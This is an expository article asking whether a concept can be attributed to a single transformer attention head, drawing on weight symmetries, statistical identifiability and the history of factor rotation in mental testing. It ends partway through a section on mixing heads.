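# Can a concept be attributed to a single attention head? Identifiability, output projections and changes of basis

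## Attention heads, the output projection and what identifiable means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its weights and activations. Weights are the numbers set by training, and activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights for a particular input. Much of this work tries to find where a network handles a given concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", such as a dog, the colour red or words of praise. In transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, researchers often locate a concept in an attention head, one of several small units that work in parallel within a layer.

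*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) ties head 6 in layer 4 of a transformer trained on Sudoku to the three middle columns of the grid. The head gathers information about the digits already placed in those columns. It then lowers the network's scores for digits that a column already holds and raises the scores for digits still missing. Replacing the head's output with its average made the lowered scores recover by about 1.43 points, while the change in a control comparison was −0.17. Attributing the column rule for the middle of the grid to this head therefore seems natural.

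A statement that attributes a concept to a single attention head may be true of the function the network computes, or only of one particular set of weights that computes it. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, and an attention layer adds its heads' outputs together before any later layer uses them. Some of what a researcher finds in a head could therefore depend on which of these sets of weights the network happens to have. Distinguishing the two cases requires some notation and a precise definition of "determined".

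### Inside an attention layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. For a text of $n$ tokens, let the $n \times d_{model}$ matrix $X$ hold the residual stream, with one row per token. Vectors are rows throughout, so weight matrices multiply from the right. Elhage and colleagues use columns, which reverses the order of every product. The formulas below leave out biases, positional encodings and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a layer uses it. Most of the normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, leaving one scaling factor per vector that varies with the input.

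Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Head $h$ has a query matrix $W_Q^h$ and a key matrix $W_K^h$, which together fix where it looks:

$$A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\left( X W_Q^h (W_K^h)^T X^T / \sqrt{d_k} \right)$$

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Row $i$ of the attention pattern $A_h$ gives the weight of each token in the text in the head's output at token $i$. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero.

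A third matrix, the value matrix $W_V^h$, fixes what the head picks up. It shrinks each token's vector to $d_k$ numbers, and the pattern then mixes the shrunken vectors:

$$Y_h = A_h X W_V^h$$

This short vector (one per token) is the head output, a name taken from Cirrincione (2026), *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*. Elhage and colleagues call it the "result vector" and use "output" for a longer vector that comes one step later. A claim about "the output of a head" can therefore refer to either vector.

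The later step is the output projection. The layer places its $H$ head outputs side by side and multiplies the joined rows by one large matrix, $W_O$. The first $d_k$ numbers in a joined row meet only the first $d_k$ rows of $W_O$, the next $d_k$ numbers meet only the next $d_k$ rows, and so on. Cutting $W_O$ into horizontal blocks $W_O^1, \dots, W_O^H$ therefore gives

$$[Y_1, Y_2, \dots, Y_H]\, W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} Y_h W_O^h$$

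The two sides are exactly equal. Engineers prefer the left side because one large multiplication runs faster. Interpretability researchers prefer the right side because it shows the head contribution, $Y_h W_O^h$, that each head adds to the residual stream. Papers that attribute a concept to particular heads, such as *From Concepts to Components* (2025), start from this sum.

BERT-base, a widely studied language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, gives an idea of the sizes.

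| Name | Formula | Size in BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $X$ | 768 numbers per token |
| Attention pattern | $A_h$ | one weight per pair of tokens |
| Query-key matrix | $W_Q^h (W_K^h)^T$ | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 |
| Head output | $Y_h = A_h X W_V^h$ | 64 numbers per token |
| Output projection | $W_O$ | 768 × 768 |
| Block for head $h$ | $W_O^h$ | 64 × 768 |
| Value-output matrix | $W_V^h W_O^h$ | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 |
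| Head contribution | $Y_h W_O^h = A_h X W_V^h W_O^h$ | 768 numbers per token |

The other half of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), comes after attention and processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number the nonlinear function produces is the activation of one neuron.

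### What it means to attribute a concept

Researchers earlier looked for concepts in individual neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, a neuron corresponds to the concept of blue if it responds strongly to the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. Many neurons fail this test because they respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have turned to concept directions. A concept direction is a vector $v$ taken to stand for a concept, and the dot product of a token's vector with $v$ measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can find such a direction by taking the difference between the average vectors of two sets of texts, or by training a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each internal vector as a sum of a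 few of them.

A direction can also come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a network's internal vectors. A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the vector, and the list of weights is a direction. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about the concept, but showing that the network uses that information requires an intervention.

To attribute a concept to a head is to claim that this head carries the concept more than other heads do. Researchers support such claims with different tests, and a head can pass one and fail another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models that behave badly in general after training on narrow bad examples. It copies one head's contribution at a time from such a model into the original model and measures how far the residual stream turns towards a direction associated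 with the bad behaviour. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a head's output to zero and compares the damage to one family of questions with the worst damage to any other family. It also trains probes on the contributions of single heads and separates each head's activity into several directions, since one head may carry more than one factor of meaning.

Where the evidence is a direction in the residual stream, the sum over heads permits exact accounts. The amount of $v$ in the layer's total is the sum of the amounts in the individual contributions:

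$$\left(\sum_h Y_h W_O^h\right) v^T = \sum_h Y_h W_O^h v^T$$

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *TPA* that the changes computed head by head in the network's final probabilities do not add up to the change made by the whole attention block, because the last softmax is nonlinear.

### Identifiable and invariant

The word "identifiable" comes from statistics and econometrics. Suppose we know only that the product of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is 6. We can identify the product and the fact that $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, but not $a$ itself, because the pair could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −2 and −3.

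Dufour and Hsiao (2008) generalize this in *identification*, their entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics. Two settings of a model's parameters are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of observable data. A function of the parameters is identifiable if it takes the same value at all observationally equivalent settings. A function can therefore be identifiable even when the parameters themselves are not, as with the product of $a$ and $b$. In practice, one also allows harmless relabellings, such as swapping heads 3 and 7 together with all their weights.

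Whether something is identifiable depends on what counts as an observation. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, found more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification in econometrics. Heckman (2023), in lecture slides on Lewbel's survey, makes the dependence on observations explicit by using a separate symbol for whatever is "known or knowable from data". A claim that something is or is not identifiable is incomplete until it specifies what that symbol stands for.

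Two sets of neural network weights are often called observationally equivalent if they compute the same function. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, defines a function-preserving change as a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Physicists and some papers on transformers call this a gauge transformation. A quantity is invariant under a given kind of change if no change of that kind alters it. For example, the length of a head's output is invariant under rotation of the head's coordinates, but not under stretching. If some function-preserving change alters a quantity, it cannot be identified from the function alone.

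### Three observers

An outside observer sees only a network's inputs and outputs. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe this position with a map from weights to functions. All the weight settings that produce the same function form a set called a fiber, and the observer can learn at most which fiber the network belongs to. In an attention layer, reordering the heads or changing coordinates inside each head gives another setting in the same fiber. The observer therefore cannot determine the individual matrices $W_Q^h$, $W_K^h$, $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, even with unlimited data.

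A downstream observer receives one summed vector, $\sum_h Y_h W_O^h$, much as a later layer does. Cirrincione argues that this observer cannot tell which head supplied which part, because infinitely many sets of contributions have the same sum. He also concedes that the projection is generically invertible when the concatenated head outputs have the same dimension as the residual stream, as in BERT-base. In that case, whether the observer can identify each head's contribution depends on whether the observer also knows $W_O$.

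There is some evidence that summing the heads' outputs makes information harder to read in practice. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested how faithfully demographic identity could be read from different places in a language model. For combinations of religion and political party, the correlation used to measure fidelity reached 0.26 in the residual stream and 0.60 in the best single head. Across layers and types of identity, the best head in a layer scored higher than that layer's residual stream at all but 3 of 186 points. Choosing the best of 32 heads biases the comparison in the heads' favor, but their advantage held for five of six types after a correction for this selection. The paper attributes the gap to dilution when the layer adds its heads together.

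An inside observer has all the weights and activations, as interpretability researchers usually do. She can compute $Y_h W_O^h$ directly for each head, so she doesn't have the downstream observer's problem of recovering it from a sum. But some of the numbers in the stored model could be changed without changing the function it computes, so she still has to ask whether the values she reads describe the computation or only the form in which someone saved it.

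The evidence may also leave her with more than one concept direction to choose from. Barez and colleagues use the example of refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline requests. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but this does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. If two directions work about equally well, they may lead her to credit different heads, even though the exact accounts above will add up for both.

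Several explanations can fit a network even when its whole computation is known. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate subnetwork. Many reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and what the neurons in a single subnetwork computed could be interpreted in several incompatible ways. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one matched it perfectly under intervention. The network had no attention heads, so the experiment does not establish how often this happens in language models. Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour or allows someone to control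 it. By that standard, "this head carries the concept" means only that the head is a useful place to intervene.

### Four questions about a claim

A statement that a head carries a concept runs together several questions with different answers.

A network's function usually determines its attention heads, up to reordering the heads and changing coordinates within them. According to *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026), these are the only general freedoms in multi-head attention. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) contains a simple exception, in which a head with value-output matrix $M$ is split in two using an idle head in the same layer. If both heads have the same attention pattern, and one has value-output matrix $0.3M$ and the other $0.7M$, the layer computes the same function as before.

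The coordinates inside a head can change without changing the head's contribution. Suppose $d_k = 2$, a token's head output is $(3, 0)$, and the two rows of $W_O^h$ are the vectors $u$ and $w$. The contribution is $3u$, and the head's second coordinate looks inactive. We can rewrite the weights so that the head output is $(3, 3)$ and the rows of the block are $u - w$ and $w$. The contribution is still $3(u - w) + 3w = 3u$, but both coordinates now look equally active. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) makes the general point that the attention output identifies only the product $W_V W_O$. Psychologists encountered the same freedom to change basis long before transformers, when they rotated the factors behind mental test scores. The residual stream has a similar freedom unless something in the architecture or the training gives it a privileged basis, a set of axes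 treated differently from other directions.

A head's score can depend on how its weights are written, even if the head computes the same function. Kim multiplies a head's query matrix by a number $c$ and divides its key matrix by $c$. The head attends to the same tokens and adds the same contribution. But the gradient, which measures how fast the network's error changes as the weights change, is divided by $c$ for the query matrix and multiplied by $c$ for the key matrix. Ranking heads by the size of such gradients can therefore give different results for the same function. Other scores are designed to avoid this problem. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) uses the symmetries of attention to derive an invariant number for each head, which measures how strongly the head can respond to the rotations that many models use to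 encode word order. In four models, this number had a correlation of between −0.55 and −0.74 with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The comparison with known heads was needed to show that the number is informative, because invariance only makes it well defined.

Finally, a concept may not belong to a single head. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a network with one layer and two heads. Its input contains two names, one of them twice, and it must output the name that occurs once. One head writes roughly the sum of the two name vectors, and the other writes roughly the correct name's vector minus the incorrect one's. When the layer adds the two outputs, the incorrect name largely cancels and the correct one remains. The second head's output also points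 partly towards the correct name by itself, but most of the answer comes from the addition.

Larger models show something similar. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a language model reassembles words that arrive in pieces. The researchers copied head outputs from one run of the model into another and measured how much of the gap between the runs this closed. Head 27 alone closed 17%, and heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, well above the 24% sum of the separate results. It was clear which heads were involved and what each contributed, but testing them one by one could not have predicted their joint effect.

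## Factor rotation in mental testing

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden variables, called factors. It began with *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), in which Spearman found a regular pattern in the correlations between pupils' scores and attributed it to one general ability, later known as *g*. From the 1930s, Louis Thurstone and other psychologists worked with several factors at once, but many different sets of abilities then fit the same scores equally well.

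### The factor model

Suppose a person takes $p$ tests. The row vector $x$ holds the scores, measured from their averages, and the row vector $f$ holds the person's amounts of $k$ hidden factors. The factor model is

$$x = f L^T + e$$

The $p \times k$ matrix $L$ contains the loadings: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of factor $j$ in test $i$. The noise $e$ covers whatever is peculiar to a single test. By convention the factors are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. If $\Psi$ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances, the scores have the covariance matrix

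$$\Sigma = L L^T + \Psi$$

Now let $R$ be any $k \times k$ rotation, so that $R R^T = I$, and replace $L$ by $LR$:

$$(LR)(LR)^T = L R R^T L^T = L L^T$$

Rotating the loadings leaves the covariances unchanged. If the factors rotate with the loadings, each person's predicted score on each test also stays the same, because $(fR)(LR)^T = f L^T$. The new factors $fR$ are still uncorrelated with variance 1, so the convention does not rule them out. The same algebra describes a rotation of the coordinates inside an attention head, with the head output in place of $f$ and the block $W_O^h$ in place of $L^T$.

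Take two verbal tests and two spatial tests, and turn the factors by 45 degrees:

| Test | Verbal | Spatial | General | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Paper folding | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Map reading | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The first two columns describe separate verbal and spatial abilities. In the last two, every test draws on a general ability, and a second, contrast factor sets spatial against verbal skill. Both versions give a correlation of 0.64 between vocabulary and reading, calculated as $0.8 \times 0.8$ in the first and $0.32 + 0.32$ in the second. Both also give a correlation of zero between vocabulary and paper folding, which in the second version is $0.24 - 0.24$. A person with 2 units of verbal and 1 unit of spatial ability in the first version has 2.12 units of the general factor and −0.71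 of the contrast factor in the second, and both versions predict a vocabulary score of 1.6.

Positive loadings on one factor are therefore weak evidence for a general ability. All four tests load on "general" here, although the verbal tests do not correlate with the spatial ones. Together, the two factors explain 64% of the variance in each verbal test and 36% in each spatial test, however the axes are rotated.

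If the factors and the noise follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, a larger sample does not help to choose between rotations, because the means and covariances contain all the information in the scores. Anderson and Rubin proved in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well in this case. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) quote the usual conclusion from the statistician Cosma Shalizi: if we can rotate the factors freely, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" They also note that the textbooks that report Anderson and Rubin's result yet recommend rotation do so because rotated factors are so often easier to interpret.

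### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that puts the most zeros in the loading matrix, a pattern he called simple structure. Each test should have a zero loading on at least one factor. For any two factors, several tests should load on one and not the other, and only a few should load on both. In a plot of the loadings on two such factors, most points lie near the origin or along two straight streaks, and the axes should run along the streaks. Thurstone wrote that when the points fill a circle evenly, the figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

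He thought his rules probably made the solution unique, but he had no proof. The rules also assume that each ability matters for some tests and not for others. In the example, the verbal and spatial loadings have four zeros, and the general and contrast loadings have none. Even if the mind actually contained a general ability and a contrast, simple structure would still return "verbal" and "spatial", because the test scores would be the same.

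Thurstone and his contemporaries chose rotations by eye, from graphs. Henry Kaiser later called this practice scientific "nonsense", and in 1958 he published varimax, which became the most popular numerical criterion. For rotated loadings $B = LR$ with entries $b_{ij}$, varimax chooses the $R$ that maximizes

$$V(R) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[ \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} b_{ij}^4 - \left( \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} b_{ij}^2 \right)^2 \right]$$

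The bracketed term is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. It is large when a factor has a few big loadings and the rest are near zero. In the example, $V$ reaches its maximum of 0.1348 for the verbal and spatial factors. Rotating those factors by 45 degrees lowers it to its minimum of 0.0098.

An older criterion, quartimax, maximizes the variance within each row of squared loadings instead. According to a commentary in Psychometrika, the journal that published Kaiser's paper, he was dissatisfied with quartimax because it makes each test simple but allows every test to have its large loading on the same factor, so it often produces a general factor. Varimax works against a general factor, so whether an analyst finds a general ability can depend on whether the formula adds up variances by row or by column.

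Kaiser also chose to give all tests equal weight. Without this step, a test whose factors explain 60% of its variance influences the rotation four times as much as a test at 30%. He admitted that he had no rational basis for preferring one weighting to another, but he offered a partial defence. He proved that, with two factors and tests that fall into two tight clusters, the weighted solution doesn't change when the researcher adds more tests to either cluster. The *Psychometrika* commentary counters that this property fails with more than two clusters, and that in Kaiser's special case it would hold even if the researcher minimized the varimax criterion instead of maximizing it.

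Harshman and Lundy (1994), in *PARAFAC*, object that varimax can reach a high value simply by running the axes through clusters of similar tests. A researcher who puts two verbal and two spatial tests into a battery may then get back the categories she started with. They prefer Thurstone's own search, which looks for large sets of tests that a factor does not affect. They consider such sets a plausible sign of a real influence.

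### Factors that are not Gaussian

The proof that all rotations fit equally well uses only covariances. If the factors are independent and their distributions are not Gaussian, the scores contain information beyond their covariances.

Suppose that verbal and spatial ability each take only the values +1 and −1, independently and with equal chances. People then fall into four equal groups, at the corners of a square. After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the general factor takes the values 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 in the four groups, and the contrast factor is zero exactly where the general factor is not. The new factors are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because knowing one gives information about the other. Only the original axes, up to order and sign, give independent factors. If the factors are instead independent Gaussians with equal variances, independence cannot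 identify the original axes, because the joint distribution is the same after any rotation.

Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994) developed a general method from this idea. Principal component analysis, the standard way of summarizing data in a few dimensions, makes components uncorrelated, or independent only "up to the second order". Independent component analysis looks for components that are as independent as possible in every respect. Wang and Seigal (2026) restate Comon's theorem for noiseless data with as many measurements as sources. Under these conditions, the mixing matrix is identifiable, up to the order and scale of the sources, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

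Rohe and Zeng use the same idea to explain why varimax works. They apply varimax to the principal components of a large data matrix and assume that the underlying factors are independent and leptokurtic. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A leptokurtic variable has a kurtosis above 3, the value for a Gaussian, which roughly means it has heavier tails. Under these assumptions, they prove that the rotation with the highest expected varimax value recovers the true factors, up to order and sign.

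The square example shows why the condition on the tails matters. Each factor has a kurtosis of 1, and rotating the factors by 45 degrees raises it to 2. Varimax applied to people's factor values would therefore choose the wrong factors, the general and contrast ones, even though Comon's theorem guarantees that the right ones are identifiable.

Thurstone's zeros are relevant to this result because Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable which is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic. For example, a variable that is zero 90% of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability has a kurtosis of 10. An analyst who checks a plot for streaks and zeros is therefore unknowingly checking the assumption that makes the rotation identifiable. Rohe and Zeng show such streaks in a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the 102,660 words they use. The streaks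 run at an angle to the principal component axes, and varimax lines them up with the axes.

Later work builds on this explanation. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) uses the same assumption in a method that finds the axes one at a time. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives conditions on the sample size, the number of factors and the kurtosis under which varimax works or fails. Kurtosis matters because tails that are only slightly heavy carry little information about the angle.

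Independence is the more doubtful assumption for mental abilities, which could easily share causes such as schooling. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) replaces it with the weaker condition that the average of one source does not depend on the value of another. The axes can still be unique, but non-Gaussianity alone no longer guarantees this.

### Changes in factor strength

Another remedy is to collect more than one table of scores. Cattell (1944) argued in *"Parallel Proportional Profiles" and other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors by Rotation* that real factors should reappear in a second dataset with the same pattern of loadings but different strengths. Generally, only one set of axes will show this relationship between the two datasets.

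Suppose the class in the example takes the four tests again after a year in which the variance of verbal ability has doubled. The covariance of the two verbal tests rises from 0.64 to 1.28, while that of the two spatial tests stays at 0.36. Verbal and spatial factors with variances of 2 and 1 fit these covariances exactly. Let the general and contrast factors have variances $g$ and $c$. The verbal and spatial tests are still uncorrelated, which requires $g = c$, and the verbal covariance requires $0.32(g + c) = 1.28$, so both variances must equal 2. But then the spatial covariance would be $0.18 \times 4 = 0.72$, twice the true value. The second set of scores therefore rules out the general and contrast factors, although both pairs of factors fit the first set equally well.

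Richard Harshman turned Cattell's idea into a model for three-way data in 1970, and Carroll and Chang arrived at the same model independently. If $x_{ijt}$ is the score of person $j$ on test $i$ on occasion $t$, then

$$x_{ijt} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{tr} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $a_{ir}$ is the loading of test $i$ on factor $r$, $b_{jr}$ is person $j$'s amount of the factor, and $c_{tr}$ is the factor's strength on occasion $t$. In this model, a factor can grow or shrink between occasions only by the same proportion for everyone, so the model does not apply if people change differently.

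Kruskal gave the best-known condition for uniqueness in *Three-way arrays* (1977). The k-rank of a matrix is the largest number $m$ such that every set of $m$ columns is linearly independent. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the matrices of the $a$, $b$ and $c$ values, the solution is unique up to the order and scale of the factors whenever

$$k_A + k_B + k_C \geq 2k + 2$$

For two factors the right side is 6, and no k-rank can exceed 2, so all three must equal 2. Strength multiplies the scores, so a doubled variance means a strength of $\sqrt{2}$. The strengths in the example are 1 and $\sqrt{2}$ for the verbal factor and 1 and 1 for the spatial factor. Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so $k_C$ is 2, as required. If both abilities had doubled in variance, the two columns of $C$ would be identical, $k_C$ would be 1, and Kruskal's condition would no longer guarantee uniqueness. The condition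 is sufficient but not necessary in general. Ten Berge and Sidiropoulos (2002), in *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC*, found unique solutions that do not meet it.

### Whether a factor is a real cause

Spearman's model has a single factor, so the only possible rotation is a change of sign. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is the product of their loadings, and any two columns of the correlation table are proportional. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and took it as evidence for general ability, but he faced an objection that no choice of axes could answer.

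Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to produce this pattern of correlations without a general factor. Each "test score" was the total of a set of dice, and two tests correlated to the extent that they shared dice. For example, a test with 20 dice and another with 21 shared five, which gives a correlation of $5/\sqrt{20 \times 21} = 0.244$. The ten tests used 145 dice in total. Of these, 109 belonged to one test each, and the other 36 were each shared by at most five tests, so nothing resembled a general factor. Yet the theoretical correlations differed on average by only 0.016 from those of a set of tests that did have one.

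Thomson and his students then threw the 145 dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. They applied Spearman's test, which compares columns of the correlation table and should give 1 for a perfect hierarchy. The average was 1.04. Thomson estimated that even a thousand subjects would not be enough to tell the two arrangements apart. Spearman replied that such an arrangement would not arise by chance. Thomson agreed that he had designed it, but said that it would still have passed the test. He concluded only that Spearman's calculations left open whether general ability was real.

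In later work Thomson proposed that the mind contains very many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. If two tests sample fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the bonds, their expected correlation is $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$. For fractions of 0.64 and 0.36 this is 0.48, exactly what a single factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 would give. Thomson now regarded *g* as a mathematical phenomenon rather than a psychological one.

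Tredoux (2025) sides with Spearman in *A gaggle of g's*, arguing that any bond in the sampling theory can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the fractions are Spearman's loadings under another name. J. C. M. Garnett made a similar point in 1920, arguing that one can always rewrite a factor theory in terms of other variables. Thomson answered that his theory made *g* composite and also made the causes behind all factors "an inextricable tangle". Tredoux's objection is strong against the theory of bonds, but it does not apply to the dice of 1916, because none of them entered more than half of the tests.

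Other critics looked for evidence outside the correlations. Hans Eysenck thought the sampling theory unlikely because of reaction times on simple tasks, while Arthur Jensen considered it too vague to refute directly. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, describe a modern version of the bonds model as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two imply very different accounts of the brain. In his notebook *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests a possible way to distinguish the two models, though he has not worked it out. If there are fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie in a space with fewer dimensions than there are tests, whereas a model with more bonds than tests seems to impose no such limit.

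In 1950 Thomson wrote that his objections would disappear if psychologists treated factors as statistical coefficients, no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. He allowed that *g* might still be real in the sense of being useful and influential in people's lives. He removed the concession from the next edition of his book.

Choosing a preferred basis therefore requires information beyond the fit, and the axes can represent causes only if that information bears on causes. Harshman and Lundy observe that principal components are unique only because the method requires them to be orthogonal and each to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible, and there is no reason to expect real influences to follow those rules. They ask that whatever fixes the axes plausibly reflect the causes at work, that the data be able to fail the test, and that no other explanation fit the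 result as well. They split a dataset in half and check that both halves give the same axes. They also analysed an experiment on how the two sides of the brain control the hands, in which the researchers had manipulated the influences and could compare the factors with their manipulations.

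## Which changes of weights leave an attention layer's function unchanged

We can change the coordinates inside an attention head even more freely than factor analysts can rotate their axes. Whether we can also mix the heads with one another matters more for attributing concepts, because if mixing preserved the function, we could spread a concept over all the heads of a layer or gather it into one.

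### Changing coordinates inside a head

Take any invertible $d_k \times d_k$ matrix $N$, and replace $W_V^h$ with $W_V^h N$ and $W_O^h$ with $N^{-1} W_O^h$. The head output becomes $Y_h N$, but the head contribution stays the same:

$$(Y_h N)(N^{-1} W_O^h) = Y_h W_O^h$$

Queries and keys allow a similar change. For any invertible $M$, replace $W_Q^h$ with $W_Q^h M$ and $W_K^h$ with $W_K^h (M^{-1})^T$. The query-key matrix, and with it every attention score, stays the same:

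$$(W_Q^h M)\left(W_K^h (M^{-1})^T\right)^T = W_Q^h M M^{-1} (W_K^h)^T = W_Q^h (W_K^h)^T$$

Because $N$ can be any invertible matrix, it can turn any nonzero head output into any other nonzero vector. A finding that coordinate 17 of some head is active on French text is therefore only guaranteed to hold for the saved version of the weights that was studied. A linear probe can be adjusted to match the change. If a probe with weights $w$ detects a concept from $Y_h$, a probe with weights $N^{-1} w$ gives exactly the same values on $Y_h N$.

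In factor analysis, the factors are by convention uncorrelated with variance 1, so we can only rotate them. No such convention applies to a head's output, so we can also stretch and skew its coordinates. The matrices $N$ and $M$ each contain $d_k^2$ free numbers. In BERT-base, that makes 8,192 per head and 1,179,648 for all 144 heads. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) similarly counts over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) calculates that the redundant share of an attention layer's weights is $1/(2H)$ for $H$ heads of the usual size. This share is 1/2 for a single full-width head and 1/24 for twelve heads.

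Separate training runs arrive at different coordinates. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, took small vision and text transformers with six layers of four heads, reset the first attention layer, and retrained that layer several times. Averaging the weights of two such networks normally gives a network with higher loss than either. Matching the order of the heads before averaging left between 62% and 91% of this excess loss, while also matching the coordinates inside each head left only 7% to 12%. Morrow changed the coordinates of a small language model's query and key weights to a standard form every 200 steps during training, and the model learned as well as before.

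The formulas so far have left out biases, which add another freedom. A bias on the keys has no effect, as Morrow shows, because it adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query and the softmax cancels it. A bias $b_V^h$ on the values adds the same vector, $b_V^h W_O^h$, to the head's contribution at every token, because each row of the attention pattern sums to one. We can move this vector into the layer's output bias without changing the layer's function.

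In models with value biases, such as GPT-2 and BERT, the function therefore fixes a head's contribution only up to a constant vector. Setting a head's contribution to zero, a common experiment, also removes the constant, so the damage depends on where the saved model stores it. Replacing the contribution with its average over many tokens, as in the Sudoku experiment, keeps the constant and gives the same result for every version of the weights.

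### Mixing heads with one another

Write $G_h = W_Q^h (W_K^h)^T$ for the query-key matrix of head $h$ and $B_h = W_V^h W_O^h$ for its value-output matrix. The layer adds $\sum_h A_h X B_h$ to the residual stream. Let $T$ be any invertible $H \times H$ matrix, with one row and one column per head, and define new patterns and new value-output matrices:

$$A'_k = \sum_h T_{kh} A_h, \qquad B'_k = \sum_h (T^{-1})_{hk} B_h$$

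The total stays the same:

$$\sum_k A'_k X B'_k = \sum_{g,h} \left( \sum_k (T^{-1})_{gk} T_{kh} \right) A_h X B_g = \sum_h A_h X B_h$$

The sum in brackets is an entry of $T^{-1} T$, so it equals 1 when $g = h$ and 0 otherwise. This transformation is the true counterpart of factor rotation, with attention patterns as the factors and value-output matrices as the loadings.

Suppose that head 1 writes information about French and head 2 writes information about colours, and take

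$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the original heads give an earlier token weights of 0.9 and 0.2, the mixed heads give it 0.725 and 0.375. The mixed value-output matrices are $1.5B_1 - 0.5B_2$ and $-0.5B_1 + 1.5B_2$, so each head's output now contains both French and colour. The total amount of French is still $0.725 \times 1.5 - 0.375 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, and the total amount of colour is still 0.2.

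The calculation is correct, but a real head cannot usually produce the mixed pattern. In a softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two weights is the difference between two scores. For tokens $j$ and $l$ competing for the attention of token $i$,

$$\log \frac{(A_h)_{ij}}{(A_h)_{il}} = \frac{x_i G_h (x_j - x_l)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

If we double the difference between the two tokens' vectors, the log ratio of their attention weights must double as well. Suppose that these two tokens receive almost all the attention, and that the log ratio is 2 in head 1 and −2 in head 2. The heads give token $j$ weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first mixed head gives it 0.69, which is a log ratio of 0.80. After we double the difference between the tokens, the original weights become 0.98 and 0.02, and the mixed weight becomes 0.74. The mixed head's log ratio is then 1.05, whereas a single query-key matrix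 would give 1.60, so no query-key matrix can produce the mixed head's attention pattern.

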